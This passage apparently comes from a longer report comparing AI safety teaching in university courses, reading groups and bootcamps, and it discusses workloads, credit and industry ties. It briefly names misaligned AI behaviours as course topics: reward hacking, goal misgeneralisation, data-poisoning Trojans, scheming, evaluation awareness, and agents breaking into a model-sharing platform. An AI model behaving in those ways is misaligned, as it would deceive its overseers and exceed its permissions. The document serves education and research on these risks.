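The findings about books are easier to trust. Four ethics courses used Cathy O'Neil's *Weapons of Math Destruction* as a main text, three used *Fairness and Machine Learning* by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, and two used Kush Varshney's *Trustworthy Machine Learning*. None of these is among the 200 works on the safety lists. Even O'Neil's book was a main text in only one ethics course in six, so ethics instructors don't seem to agree on a canon either.

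Andrews and colleagues compared main texts, which safety instructors rarely use, so the absence of overlap is weak evidence that the readings differ. Niekum, for example, tells students there will be no textbook. Comparing weekly papers would be a better test, and some of Princeton's would fit easily into an ethics course. One is a case study by Alexandra Chouldechova and colleagues of an algorithm that helped staff on a child maltreatment hotline decide which calls to investigate. Another argues that language models can't stand in for human research participants because they portray identity groups badly.

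The other study, *Bridging Technical AI, Societal Impacts, and Workforce Competencies in AI Education* (Zare, Ramesh and Faklaris, 2026), looked at topics and skills instead of readings. It began with three courses in one AI degree programme and searched public collections for more, including a registry of 335 courses. It confirmed 16 as relevant and has so far mapped six in depth, recording the technical systems each course taught, the social harms it covered, and the professional skills students practised.

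All six courses covered harms such as bias, surveillance and loss of jobs, which was inevitable because the sample included only courses that dealt with social impacts. Courses with detailed technical content tended to explain better how harms arise but paid less attention to governance and communication. Courses with stronger social criticism often discussed harms at length without fully explaining how they arise. Instructors seldom graded professional skills explicitly, even when a project required them.

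Zare and colleagues describe this as work in progress, and three of the six courses came from the degree programme they started with. The pattern could still plausibly appear in safety courses. For example, one lecture may explain how a loan model learns from biased records and another how lenders have treated minorities, without connecting the two. Zare and colleagues found the best connections where a single case or project required both kinds of knowledge. Henderson put law and economics in separate weeks at the end of term, so students at Princeton could also miss the connection, although they could make it themselves in a project.

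Individual courses suggest that the two fields share questions more often than readings. Stanford Embedded Ethics' *Reinforcement Learning* describes a module on value alignment within a technical course. Students consider whether a chatbot should follow a user's intentions, preferences or best interests, or do what is morally right. These can all differ. Someone who asks for a very strict diet plan intends to lose weight quickly and might prefer a cheerful answer, but it could be in their interest to hear that the plan is dangerous. The module raises the question of whose intentions count with students who might have enrolled only to learn reinforcement learning.

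Slides for Stanford University's course on moral agents link to the same DeepMind post on reward hacking that Henderson suggested. The University of Pennsylvania's *Ethical Algorithm Design CIS 4230/5230* began in January 2026 with two required articles on responsible AI by Michael Kearns, one of them written with Roth. The course counts towards an engineering ethics requirement for several degrees. A student could take both this course and Roth's alignment course and encounter Roth's work on quite different problems.

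On this evidence, ethics courses and safety courses are poor substitutes for each other. Someone who has read O'Neil will know how a scoring system can trap poor people but may never have heard of reward hacking. Only one of the 49 works on Utah's list is about ethics, so its students could learn about safety but little about ethics.

### From the list to the classroom

A reading list doesn't show what students actually read. Barak's students commented on the required readings on a shared platform, where he could see what confused them. He reported that many left substantive comments but some did not. Students presumably engaged less with the optional readings.

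Students may also read a good deal that is not on any reading list. Stanford University (2025) told CS 120 students that citing only papers from the curriculum would not be enough for the final project. A project group might therefore read a dozen unassigned papers on one method.

The courses overlap more than a count of shared titles suggests, because lectures also covered some of the same work. Princeton's list doesn't include the paper on deliberative alignment that Harvard students had to read, but Barak presented it to the Princeton class in person. Nicholas Carlini also spoke to both classes.

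Lists may also grow more alike because instructors copy from one another. One reply to Barak's *Call for suggestions*, for example, linked to the materials from an earlier Princeton course. If five courses assign the same paper in 2028, all five instructors could have independently judged it essential, or four could have copied the choice from the fifth.

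## Reading groups and outside fellowships, and what credit adds

Organisers of reading groups and outside fellowships copy whole curricula from one another, often at the author's invitation. Many people learned about alignment through these programmes before their universities taught it. Most of the programmes are free, and some take more time than a university course, so it isn't obvious what a student gains by studying the subject for credit.

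### A week in a reading group

Richard Ngo's curriculum for AGI Safety Fundamentals became a common starting point. *AGI Safety Fundamentals alignment curriculum* describes a weekly format in which participants prepare for about two hours, then discuss the readings with a facilitator for an hour and a half. Organisers group participants by prior knowledge. Participants don't need a background in machine learning but should be comfortable with basic statistics and mathematical notation. An optional introductory week covers neural networks.

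Week 2 is about why an AI might end up with the wrong goals. Ngo estimates that the four core readings take 90 minutes. Participants read a DeepMind post about systems that exploited badly written rewards and part of Langosco's paper on goal misgeneralisation. They also read a chapter on power-seeking from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and part of a paper by Ngo on how these problems could arise in deep learning.

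They spend the rest of the two hours on an exercise of their choice. One option is to explain why the systems in the DeepMind post are not examples of goal misgeneralisation. Those systems learned to pursue rewards that were wrong, whereas the program in Langosco's game learned the wrong goal even though its reward was right. Someone who had skimmed the readings would probably confuse the two and discover the mistake at the meeting.

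Ngo also supplies discussion prompts that participants don't have to prepare for. In one, he quotes Paul Christiano's definition of an aligned AI as one that is trying to do what its operator wants, and asks what it would mean for an AI to be aligned to a group. A reading group might spend ten minutes on that question, while Aaron Roth's course at Penn has a whole unit on it, including theorems.

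Ngo didn't set out to teach programming or machine learning, and sometimes assigned a blog post about a paper instead of the paper. Roughly the first half of the programme covers reasons for concern and the second half proposed solutions. Participants then have about four weeks for a project and present it at a final session.

### From Cambridge to BlueDot Impact

Effective Altruism Cambridge, a local group in the effective altruism movement, ran the early rounds of the programme, which then moved to BlueDot Impact, a London-based non-profit founded in 2022. BlueDot ran it as AI Safety Fundamentals and added shorter courses, such as the *5-day Intro to Transformative AI course*, which took three hours a day.

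Landes's *Running Versions of BlueDot Impact's Courses (2026)* lists four courses, on AGI strategy, technical AI safety, AI governance and biosecurity. Most people start with *AGI Strategy*, which has five units. For each unit, participants spend three hours reading and writing, and two hours on a video call with about eight others. They can do one unit a day or one a week.

BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety* has six units on subjects including RLHF, interpretability, evaluations and AI control, which means limiting the damage a model could do even if it is misaligned. Applicants should know roughly how developers train a language model, and BlueDot offers a two-hour introduction for those who don't. After the course, participants can apply for a 30-hour project with weekly mentoring.

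The purpose has changed too. Ngo offered a high-level understanding of the alignment problem, while BlueDot wants people to change what they work on and says it runs a "talent pipeline". Its AGI Strategy course ends with each participant writing a personal action plan. A university instructor may hope that students go into safety research, but would find it hard to justify assigning such a plan as homework.

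### Student groups at MIT and Brown

The student groups at MIT and Brown both run eight-week programmes with no work between meetings. In the Brown AI Safety Team's autumn 2024 programme, each two-hour meeting consists of about an hour of reading and an hour of discussion. Everyone has therefore had time to do the reading before the discussion, which few university instructors can count on. The format also limits how much a group can cover. A Brown group would have to drop about a third of Ngo's 90 minutes of reading for week 2.

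At MAIA, the MIT group, participants meet in small sections with experienced teaching assistants. Its spring 2026 curriculum follows much the same order as Ngo's.

| Week | Ngo, archived version | MAIA, spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the start | Introduction to machine learning (optional) | Introduction to machine learning (self-paced) |
| 1 | Artificial general intelligence | Transformative AI and its current trajectory |
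| 2 | Goals and misalignment | Outer alignment |
| 3 | Threat models and types of solutions | Inner alignment |
| 4 | Learning from humans | Threat models |
| 5 | Breaking tasks down for better supervision | Control and scalable oversight |
| 6 | Interpretability | Interpretability and evaluations |
| 7 | Agent foundations, governance and careers | Governance and liability |
| 8 | Projects, four weeks later | Research and careers |

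MAIA gives misaligned goals two weeks instead of one and treats RLHF as part of outer alignment. It has added AI control and dropped agent foundations (the mathematical study of idealised agents) and the project. Governance, which used to share a meeting with two other subjects, now has its own, covering tort law, the regulation of computing power and American export controls on China.

Eight meetings don't leave much time for any one topic. MAIA's week on threat models covers instrumental convergence, power-seeking, bioterrorism, cyberwarfare and gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence over society bit by bit. If the meeting lasted two hours, as they do at Brown, each topic would get an average of 24 minutes, including any reading.

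For the summer 2026 programme, MAIA renamed the first week "Trends & Timelines" but kept its description. Only the week on interpretability and evaluations has new content. The organisers removed alignment auditing and tests of what models can do and tend to do, and added evaluation awareness (a model recognising that it is being tested), natural language autoencoders (which put a model's internal activity into words) and methods for detecting deception.

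These programmes overlap with the university courses more in topics than in readings. Ngo's second week shares the most readings with a university course, since Henderson's list at Princeton also includes Langosco's paper, the DeepMind post and two of that week's optional readings. MAIA's topics include RLHF and goal misgeneralisation but not cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which is on three of the four university lists. Neither MAIA nor Ngo gives a week to social choice.

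### Programmes that teach skills

Some people thought that reading and discussion were poor preparation for research. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, spent eight months developing the course Introduction to ML Safety. According to *Announcing the Introduction to ML Safety course*, people are unlikely to make much progress until they understand existing research, and it is very hard to gain that understanding from a list of posts and papers. A list doesn't explain how results relate to each other or give readers a way to find out what they have misunderstood.

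Hendrycks and his colleagues also thought that most existing material assumed people were unusually open to the idea that AI could cause a catastrophe. They wanted machine-learning researchers who weren't so open to it to take the course, so they kept most of the discussion of existential risk for the last of its seven sections. They included lectures and assignments partly because they hoped universities would teach the course.

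An early section draws on safety engineering to divide risk into hazard, exposure and vulnerability. For a flood, these would be how high the river rises, how many houses stand in its path and how badly water damages them. If the three multiply, halving each cuts the risk to an eighth, even though no single measure comes close to solving the problem. The course treats alignment as a way to reduce hazards from the model itself, and monitoring as a way to reduce people's exposure to them.

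Students then write programs, including one to detect "Trojans", hidden behaviours that an attacker plants by tampering with a model's training data. The model behaves normally until it receives a particular input. Someone who has searched for a Trojan and failed to find it will understand why a good test score doesn't prove that a model is safe, probably better than someone who has only discussed the problem.

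The Center for AI Safety later aimed at a wider audience with *AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, a textbook and online course. According to *Featured Projects*, course participants spend the last four weeks on a project. Projects from 2025 ranged from attacks on optimisation methods to China's computing capacity.

ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, involves more programming. It is a five-week bootcamp in London, and the first week is optional. Participants mostly work in pairs on structured exercises, with teaching assistants available to help. For the latest edition, in October and November 2026, ARENA scheduled a week each on neural networks, interpretability, reinforcement learning and evaluations, then a week for a project, ideally replicating a research paper.

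Participants build many of the things that university students read about. They write and train their own version of GPT-2, an early language model, and learn to implement RLHF. The reinforcement learning topics also include GRPO, the scoring method from *DeepSeekMath* that Barak's students read about. Someone who has implemented it is more likely to notice, for instance, that the formula divides by the standard deviation of a group's rewards, which is zero when every answer gets the same reward.

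Other organisers have borrowed the material. OAISI's *Alignment Research Bootcamp Oxford* condensed some of it into two weeks in summer 2025. A Finnish version for 12 people, described in *Lessons from organizing a technical AI safety bootcamp*, had five weeks of remote study and one week of in-person research.

### Counting the hours

Published schedules make it possible to estimate how much time each kind of programme takes.

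| Programme | With others | Alone | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown's reading group | 8 × 2 = 16 | 0 | 16 |
| Ngo's curriculum, weeks 1–7 | 7 × 1.5 = 10.5 | 7 × 2 = 14 | 24.5, plus a project |
| BlueDot's AGI Strategy | 5 × 2 = 10 | 5 × 3 = 15 | 25 |
| Harvard's CS 2881R | 13 × 2.75 = 35.75 | 13 × 5.47 = 71 | About 107 |
| ARENA, all five weeks | 25 × 6 = 150 | 8 | About 158 |

The figure of 5.47 hours a week outside class comes from the course evaluation that Harvard (2025) collected from students. Only 32 of 65 students answered that question, and one standard deviation either side of their average gives a range of about 59 to 154 hours for the whole course. ARENA's total assumes about six hours of work a day, excluding lunch and breaks, and includes eight hours of preparation. For the 2023 edition, ARENA aimed to give participants at least 240 hours, which would mean at least 9.6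 hours a day over 25 days.

Harvard's course therefore took nearly seven times as long as Brown's reading group, but only about two thirds as long as ARENA. Courses for credit take more time than reading groups but not more than bootcamps, contrary to the usual claim that credit adds time. At Oxford, even the students' two-week bootcamp would take about 60 hours at ARENA's pace, twice as long as Fazl Barez's course that October.

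Courses taken for credit don't always have many class hours. A master's course on AI safety at two French universities meets for 14 hours over seven sessions, less than Brown's reading group. The French students also do a project, so most of the difference between the course and the reading group has to come from work outside class.

Official workloads can be higher. Abdelnabi, Andriushchenko and Geiping (2026), in *AI Safety*, list six credit points for their course at Tübingen, which has two hours of lectures and two of exercises a week. A European credit point stands for 25 to 30 hours of work, so the course comes to 150 to 180 hours, about as many as ARENA, though students may do less than the university expects.

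### Starting quickly and changing quickly

Anyone can start a reading group without persuading a department. Landes invites anyone to use BlueDot's materials without asking, as long as they credit BlueDot and don't present the course as BlueDot's own. A student society can issue certificates in its own name. At the University of Virginia, the student group VAISI took applications in autumn 2026 for introductory fellowships in AI safety and AI policy.

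AI Safety Montréal's *AGI Strategy course* follows BlueDot's curriculum on five Monday evenings in November and December 2026, with 10 to 12 people meeting in person. Participants need no technical background, and the sessions can be in French. A university would probably find it harder to arrange a course like this for working adults.

The group's material is also very recent, with 12 of the 27 core readings it names dating from 2026. The first unit includes a case study of the Hugging Face incident in July 2026, when AI agents broke into a platform for sharing models. By comparison, at least six of the 35 Harvard entries counted earlier were from the year of the class, though several have no date. None of the group's 27 core readings is among the four works that recur on the university lists.

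Updating a curriculum quickly matters most when it teaches technical skills. ARENA warned in its account of its May and June 2026 edition that leading techniques in AI safety can become obsolete "within a matter of months". It had just added a chapter on alignment science and new material on AI control and interpretability. Someone trained on a three-year-old version of the curriculum could still write a neural network but might be unfamiliar with the methods a safety team uses.

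Even so, a university course can change just as fast if the instructor wants it to. One Harvard student praised Barak for assigning papers published the same week, whereas MAIA changed one week's content between spring and summer. How fast a syllabus changes seems to depend more on who runs the course than on whether it carries credit.

Offering credit slows the revision of a course a little, and for good reason. Harvard students complained that readings arrived late and that some requirements changed with less than a week's notice. This would be a nuisance in a reading group, but students have a better reason to object when their grades depend on the work.

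Non-credit programmes are not all open to everyone. Landes explains that people have to apply to join an official BlueDot cohort, and that BlueDot will cancel a local cohort if too few applicants meet its standard. ARENA received 571 applications for its early summer edition and selected 30 or 35 people (it gives both figures), or roughly one in 16 to 19. At Harvard, 274 people filled in an interest form and 65 took the class, or about one in four. An interest form takes much less effort than ARENA's coding test, so the gap might narrow if Harvard counted only serious applicants.

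But the two programmes exclude different people. According to *AI Safety Course Intro Blog*, applicants to Barak's class had to be enrolled at Harvard or MIT and complete an assignment. ARENA accepts people from anywhere and pays for their travel, food and housing, but they must already know how to program and be free for at least four weeks. A 40-year-old nurse could join neither programme but could apply to the group in Montréal.

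One drawback of running a group without a professor is that nobody has to check what the facilitator knows. BlueDot offers its facilitator training online, which helps, but a volunteer who misunderstands goal misgeneralisation could still teach the mistake to a dozen people. But a willing professor may be hard to find. One commenter under *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard's first AI safety course* worried that people who care most about safety rarely get to teach it, because of who becomes a professor of computer science.

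### What students get for a grade

A student who takes alignment for credit can usually drop another course, whereas a reading group adds to a full timetable. That is probably why the organisers at MIT and Brown promise no homework. If they asked for the five and a half hours a week that Harvard's students reported, many participants would stop coming around the time of their first exams.

Some non-credit programmes use money to create a similar commitment. AI Safety Montréal's *AI Safety Technical Fundamentals* offers up to 14 nine-to-five Saturdays of work on ARENA's material and recommends three or four hours of study during the week. Participants pay a $300 deposit, refunded if they finish the plan they agreed with the instructor. The organisers waive it for anyone who finds it a barrier.

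Someone who came every Saturday would spend 14 × 8 = 112 hours there, including lunch, and another 42 to 56 hours at home. That is about as long as ARENA, but someone with a job could do it. One ARENA participant said the main benefit wasn't faster learning but "the structure and motivation for it to actually happen". A deposit can also provide some of that structure and motivation, but it can't give a student a lighter timetable, which is the strongest part of the argument about time.

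Feedback is a weaker argument for credit than it sounds. Harvard's students rated the feedback on their work 3.59 out of 5, slightly below the department's average, and nine of the 32 who answered called it fair or unsatisfactory. ARENA's participants can use a messaging app to call for a teaching assistant whenever they get stuck. Someone with a bug in a training loop needs help within minutes, so a comment on a paper three weeks later would come too late.

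For research projects, slower feedback can be more valuable. Every Harvard project group had to write a one-page proposal and discuss it with a teaching assistant, usually for half an hour. The assistant could warn the group that its question was too broad, or that its result would mean little without a comparison. ARENA also supervises participants' projects, but they have only a week, which leaves little time to start again.

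Reading groups assign less work that can receive feedback than courses for credit do. A facilitator can correct a spoken mistake, but quieter participants may go eight weeks without anyone noticing what they have misunderstood. The critiques that Scott Niekum requires at UMass Amherst would reveal such misunderstandings to a careful reader.

Depth doesn't depend on credit either. Courses like Niekum's and Roth's go much further into theory than any of the reading groups, and few people would work through Arrow's theorem and its proofs in a one-hour evening meeting. But one Harvard student warned others not to expect to learn more machine learning from the course there. ARENA covers how to build and examine models in more depth than Harvard's course does, but it covers law, economics and whose values a model should follow in less.

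The most convincing argument for credit is that it can attract a wider range of students. ARENA advertises mainly where people already interested in AI safety will see it, and favours applicants who are likely to work in the field. BlueDot aims its strategy course at people who doubt that AI companies have a serious plan. These are sensible ways to recruit future safety researchers, but they will miss people who have never thought about the subject or who suspect it's overblown.

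A course catalogue reaches those people. When Harvard asked students why they had enrolled, 14 said the class met a degree requirement and 22 said they took it as an elective (they could give more than one reason). One wrote that they weren't very worried about AI risk but valued the range of views. The staff of Barak's class considered applicants' interest when choosing whom to admit, so an ordinary elective with no entry task would probably attract more sceptics.

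Sceptics are useful to the rest of a reading group. If six people who have read the same essays discuss whether AI will seek power, they may assume it will and spend the hour on how soon. Someone who asks why anyone would build such a system makes the others defend a step in the argument they had stopped noticing.

### Material that moves both ways

The two kinds of teaching have already borrowed a good deal from each other. The clearest case is the French master's course with 14 hours of classes, whose original syllabus drew loosely on AI Safety Fundamentals. The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) offered the course for credit at the École normale supérieure in Paris and through a master's programme in mathematics and machine learning, then began turning it into a textbook.

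A curriculum that began outside universities became a credit course and then a book, the *AI Safety Atlas* (Grey, Segerie and colleagues, 2024), which reading groups now use. CeSIA's *AI Safety Courses* lists the master's course at ENS Ulm and ENS Paris-Saclay among the book's users, along with bootcamps and student groups in countries including India, Hungary and Brazil.

Courses for credit gave the authors a regular audience, with about 100 students a year using the material at the two French schools, according to CeSIA's *Impact*. Non-credit programmes reached many more people, with 250 a year at the ML4Good bootcamps and more than 300 in a single quarter of 2025 through AI Safety Collab, a network of local groups. CeSIA also counts the University of British Columbia among its universities, with 30 to 50 students at a time. But its list of courses describes one programme there as a seven-week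 reading group, so the total for universities probably includes people who received no credit.

The requirements for a certificate can be close to those for passing a credit course. To earn a certificate for a course based on the Atlas, participants usually have to attend at least 80% of the sessions (missing no more than one in an eight-week course), read the textbook, take part in discussions and submit a project or equivalent. Someone who did all this might well have learned more than a student who barely passed a credit course, though an admissions office would probably give more weight to the credit.

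Jay Chooi, who helped run Harvard's AI Safety Student Team, took Barak's class partly to learn about threats he might have overlooked, according to the notes he and his colleagues wrote on the first lecture. His co-author Natalia Siwek wanted a more academic grounding. The reading groups are probably leaving some things out if someone who helps introduce others to the subject expects to find gaps in his own knowledge.

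The class also depended on the movement. Most project groups chose to meet the head teaching assistant, who by their own account was the staff member most committed to AI safety. Barak had the standing to offer the course and attract well-known speakers, but much of the detailed advice came from the assistant, who already knew the field's literature and open questions. Without such an assistant, a willing professor at another university would find the same course harder to run.

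The student group, AISST, continued its own *Introductory Technical AI Safety Fellowship* in autumn 2025, while Barak's class was running, and took applications for another round in spring 2026. The group also accepts some students from other Boston-area universities and people who aren't students. About 200 of the people who filled in the form for Barak's class never took it, and some of them could still spend an evening a week on the subject with AISST.

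## Ties to AI companies and funders

Boaz Barak is a part-time professor at Harvard and works the rest of the time on OpenAI's alignment team. Having both jobs helped him bring well-known speakers to Harvard. It also means his students learn about AI safety from an employee of one of the companies they are discussing.

A lecturer's ties to an AI company can affect what students learn even if he is honest and accurate. If he has time to cover only three safeguards out of ten, he will probably choose the ones he knows best. If he worked on two of them at the company, students will hear more about its approach than about the alternatives.

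Barak describes much the same problem in *Learnings from AI safety course so far*, posted a few weeks into the autumn 2025 term. He found it easier to get speakers from OpenAI, and he was more familiar with subjects such as deliberative alignment and the company's model specification. He wasn't yet sure how well he was handling the conflict.

### What Barak told his students

Barak put a note about the potential conflict of interest in the Harvard University syllabus. He said the class would discuss models from several providers and encouraged students to use several companies' models in their own work. Anyone uncomfortable with his position could contact him, the other staff or the administration of Harvard's engineering school. He also said he would consider it a great success if graduates worked on AI safety anywhere, including at OpenAI's competitors, non-profits and governments.

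Being able to go to the administration is useful because students may not want to complain about Barak to him or his assistants. The welcome for people who join competitors counters the suspicion that the course recruits for OpenAI. But disclosure helps students only if they know what to correct for. Someone who knows where Barak works can discount his praise for an OpenAI method, but a newcomer can't easily tell when a criticism is missing.

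### Who came to speak

The autumn 2025 schedule names ten guests. Barak also listed Joel Becker of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, among his confirmed speakers.

| Employer | Guests | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Ziad Reslan, Ronnie Chatterji, Bowen Baker, Leo Gao | Content policies, economic effects, interpretability |
| Anthropic | Nicholas Carlini, Keri Warr, Jack Lindsey | Security, interpretability |
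| Google DeepMind | Neel Nanda | Interpretability |
| Redwood Research | Buck Shlegeris | Scheming and deception |
| Apollo Research | Marius Hobbhahn | Scheming and deception |
| METR | Joel Becker | Not given |

Eight of the eleven guests on the schedule worked for companies that build frontier models, including four from OpenAI. There were probably other guests, since one student praised "the economists' presentations" and Chatterji is the only economist listed.

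Four out of eleven is a modest share for the instructor's own employer, OpenAI, but two of the four were the only named guests in their classes. Reslan taught content policies and Chatterji taught economic effects. The interpretability class had guests from three companies, who could disagree with one another. Reslan could explain how a company decides what its chatbot may discuss, but he was badly placed to argue that companies shouldn't be making that decision. Chatterji, as OpenAI's chief economist, was in a similar position on whether AI will put people out of work. In autumn 2026, two academic economists taught the session on economic effects instead.

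Counting guests also leaves out Barak, who taught most of the 2025 lectures. One reader of his post was surprised that he found outside speakers harder to get, since other AI safety programmes had attracted plenty. That reader suggested cold emails, and another offered to help. Barak replied with a list of seven confirmed guests from outside OpenAI. He explained that people at OpenAI accepted more often and that he knew from the inside who there would suit the class. That is a sensible way to choose any one speaker, but if an instructor chooses most speakers that way, many of them will be colleagues.

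Speakers from rival companies can provide a useful check on some of each other's claims. An Anthropic researcher, for example, has no reason to flatter OpenAI's work on interpretability. But they are unlikely to challenge beliefs their companies share, such as that it is acceptable to keep building more capable models before anyone knows how to align them reliably. Speakers from a fourth or fifth company would probably believe this too.

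Some of this dependence on industry is due to the subject. All five required readings for the session on training language models came from companies (two from OpenAI, two from DeepSeek and one from Anthropic), but an instructor with no company ties might well have assigned the same readings.

OpenAI may also have learned something from the class. In the session on model specifications, groups of students wrote their own. Barak found the discussion fascinating and thought some of it might influence how he thinks about future changes to OpenAI's specification. Few courses give students even that much influence over a product, but the company also benefits from their work.

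### "Gospel"

In Harvard's end-of-term evaluation, one student wrote that the course "takes current industry work on AI safety as gospel". The student thought much of this work was speculative and full of problems, and wanted far more whole-class discussion. The student also thought staff should have encouraged people to question the guests' work, and objected that staff recorded almost every meeting and put it on YouTube, which the student called "one way to make sure discussions will never become too controversial".

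These complaints appear in almost the same words under several questions, so they probably come from one of the 44 respondents. Other students shared part of the criticism. *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard's first AI safety course* reports a "reasonably strong desire" for more time to question speakers and more encouragement to challenge contested claims. Only a few people felt that the recordings discouraged frank discussion. The head teaching assistant had ChatGPT summarise 21 responses to a separate questionnaire, so these phrases only roughly indicate how many students agreed.

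Nearly everyone who answered the official evaluation's question about controversial topics said they felt comfortable expressing their views. This is good evidence that students weren't afraid to speak, but it doesn't show that the class spent enough time on disagreement. One student gave the example that Barak kept mentioning people who criticise the effect of language models on the climate, and partly disagreed with them, but never held a class discussion about it.

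The complaint also omits a benefit of the recordings. Someone who suspects that an OpenAI employee's lecture was an advertisement for the company can watch it and check, if the speaker agreed to be recorded. Barak's syllabus let guests ask staff not to record their talks. A student who wanted to criticize a guest's research might reasonably have wanted the same option, since a clumsy question could stay online for years. Staff could keep most of the benefit by recording the lecture but not the discussion.

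Many students praised the range of views, and they came away with different ones. One now thought AI safety was the world's most important problem. Another took some risks more seriously but still thought that in the near future AI would be a normal technology whose worst harms would be things like scams, cyberattacks and lost jobs. A third had become less afraid of rapid progress. If the course had successfully pushed a company line, their conclusions should have been more alike. This is weak evidence, though, because students arrived with different opinions and may have kept them.

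Some of the course's admirers and its harshest critic describe much the same class. One admirer valued learning about the conversations inside OpenAI and Anthropic. The critic told future students that the course was good for learning how the industry thinks about safety, but might frustrate people who wanted to discuss the subject and form their own opinion. A course like this is worth having because insiders can teach things that outsiders don't know, and it is a problem mainly if it is a university's only safety course.

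### Plans for self-improving AI

A commenter on *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard's first AI safety course* worried that courses like Barak's would dismiss dangers such as recursive self-improvement and concentrate on short-term harms that could embarrass AI companies. OpenAI's alignment blog says the company wants to develop and deploy AI capable of recursive self-improvement. The commenter considered this extremely dangerous and compared it to making mirror-life bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules that immune systems might fail to recognise.

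Another commenter replied that being close to OpenAI needn't be a problem if the instructor makes clear that working with a leading AI company is controversial, or at least that many reasonable people find the companies' conduct highly irresponsible. The commenter "somewhat" trusted that the Harvard course had handled this reasonably.

Barak's class spent a whole session on the subject in 2025, and Qin and colleagues wrote up the session. Its 13 readings are mainly about whether the process will take off, how fast it might go and what it would do to the economy. The commenter was asking whether a company should attempt it at all, and a class could spend nearly three hours estimating how quickly software will improve without reaching that question.

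According to Barak, the guests for the same topic in autumn 2026 were the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and a former OpenAI researcher who has publicly criticised the company. Inviting a critic of his employer to discuss its most contested plans is better evidence of independence than a disclaimer, though Barak uses disclaimers too. His essay imagining how AI could have gone badly wrong by 2030 includes a note that his opinions don't represent OpenAI or Harvard.

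### Visiting speakers and free tools

Instructors who don't work at a company can still bring its staff into the classroom. Barak, for example, presented a method from his own company when he visited Henderson's seminar at Princeton. In 2025 the speakers on mental health in Stanford's CS 120 came from OpenAI, whose chatbot some people in distress turn to. The instructors of UMass Amherst's *Computer Science 692PA* (2025), a one-credit seminar on safety, privacy and security, planned to invite researchers from universities and industry.

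A visit by one company researcher affects a course much less than an instructor's part-time job at the company does, because the instructor still chooses the other topics. Henderson's debates are also a good answer to the "gospel" complaint, because students are assigned to criticise a famous laboratory's work and don't have to risk seeming rude by volunteering. Harvard could use the same format with guests by having two students read a speaker's paper in advance and prepare objections.

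Companies also provide tools. The AI company Thinking Machines gave students in Yu-Xiang Wang's course at UC San Diego access to Tinker, its service for retraining models, which partly supported homework, demonstrations and student projects. The course page includes a thank-you to the company and a statement that recognising a sponsor doesn't influence grading, content or academic policies. At Harvard, one student thanked Barak for OpenAI credits and for covering computing costs.

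Free access lets students run experiments they couldn't otherwise afford, but it can also affect what they study. Credits for a model that runs only on a company's servers let students send it prompts and read its answers, but not examine its internal activity. A group with free credits and no other budget therefore has a reason to choose a project on jailbreaks over one on interpretability, even if the sponsor says nothing about content. An instructor can reduce this effect by also paying for computers that run open models.

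### Paying for copies of the Harvard course

Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, supports a good deal of work on AI safety. One of its grantmakers commented under the teaching assistant's post that "we'd be excited to see more universities put on this seminar". The grantmaker invited faculty and graduate students at research universities who wanted to run a version of it to fill in a form, and said the funder might be able to help with administrative costs.

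The comment doesn't mention an amount or any conditions on course content. It is an offer, so it shows what the funder would like universities to teach, but not whether its money has changed any course.

The case for accepting outside funding is that a new seminar needs work that a department may not have budgeted for. One Harvard student said the course was disorganised because a single teaching fellow had devised the assignments while the other staff were "rather tuned-out". Paying a second organiser would help.

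The computing for such a course is fairly cheap. Barak reimbursed each group about $50 for the first project and up to about $500 for the final one, though most groups spent much less. Even full reimbursement for 65 students in groups of two to four would total about $9,000 to $18,000. A grant of that size could make an instructor less dependent on companies' free credits.

The case against outside funding is that a funder can shape what universities teach without interfering in any course. Suppose 20 professors want to teach a seminar like Barak's and another 20 want to teach one on the power of AI companies. Without outside money, five in each group persuade their departments to offer the course. If grants double the first group's success rate, there will be ten seminars like Barak's and five on the power of AI companies. Each course is still what its professor wanted to teach, but a student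 looking through course catalogues would get a different idea of the subject.

Copying one course would also copy its gaps. If ten universities used Barak's 2025 plan unchanged, students at all ten would hear about content policies only from the companies' side, unless their instructor invited a critic.

Coefficient Giving doesn't sell AI models, so its interests differ from OpenAI's. It also funds research that challenges the emphasis on current systems. CoRe Safe AI, a Carnegie Mellon University research centre that thanks Coefficient Giving for its funding, warns that focusing entirely on today's AI could distract researchers from future problems. Both kinds of work take the dangers of advanced AI seriously, so this would do little to reassure someone who thinks those dangers are exaggerated.

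A funder could respond to that objection by offering the same help to any instructor with a serious plan for teaching about AI's risks, including those who expect most of those risks to be ordinary. It could also publish rejected applications, with the applicants' permission, so that outsiders could see whether sceptics did worse.

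## How students are assessed and what is known about results

A funder that pays universities to copy Barak's course will want to know what students gain from it. Good coursework is weaker evidence of learning than it used to be, because a language model can now write a decent essay on reward hacking or the code for a small experiment.

### Replications at Harvard

To apply for a place in autumn 2025, students had to submit Homework Zero, which Barak set at the end of *AI Safety Course Intro Blog*. According to *CS 2881r AI safety week 1 introduction*, they replicated a 2025 paper by Turner and colleagues on "model organisms" of emergent misalignment, models that researchers train to show the problem so that they can study it. Applicants had to retrain a model and measure how its behaviour changed, and they would need the same skills for later projects.

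For the midterm project, students reproduced a result from one of five papers with a small change, such as different prompts or another model. The final project was a poster and a paper of five to ten pages in the style of a major machine-learning conference. Groups could extend a replication or try something new. Two groups, for example, looked for a small set of questions whose answers would identify the model.

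The Harvard University syllabus encouraged students to use generative AI "as much as they can" and told them to expect more ambitious assignments because of it. Staff don't have to police AI use under this policy, but they still have to judge the results. The head teaching assistant therefore wanted tasks that were hard to do and easy to check. For example, a student might need a week to reproduce a paper's graph of how often a retrained model gives harmful answers, but a grader can compare it with the original in a minute.

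The twist was meant to stop students from just having a coding agent run the paper's published code. The assistant thought this worked well enough in 2025 but that better AI tools might eventually make it too easy.

If a grader looks mainly for a matching graph, a group whose graph doesn't match has a reason to keep adjusting the experiment until it does, a problem similar to reward hacking. The original result may have been fragile, and learning that would be more useful than another successful replication. Barak wrote of the weekly student experiments that hearing about dead ends may be even more useful to researchers than hearing about a finished product. Those experiments earned no credit and didn't replace any other work, though the head teaching assistant would now give credit for them.

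### Debates, quizzes and a short report

At Princeton, Henderson's paper debates counted for 35% of the grade. The audience's scoring scale (1, 3, 5, 6, 8 and 10) has no midpoint, so everyone had to lean for or against the paper.

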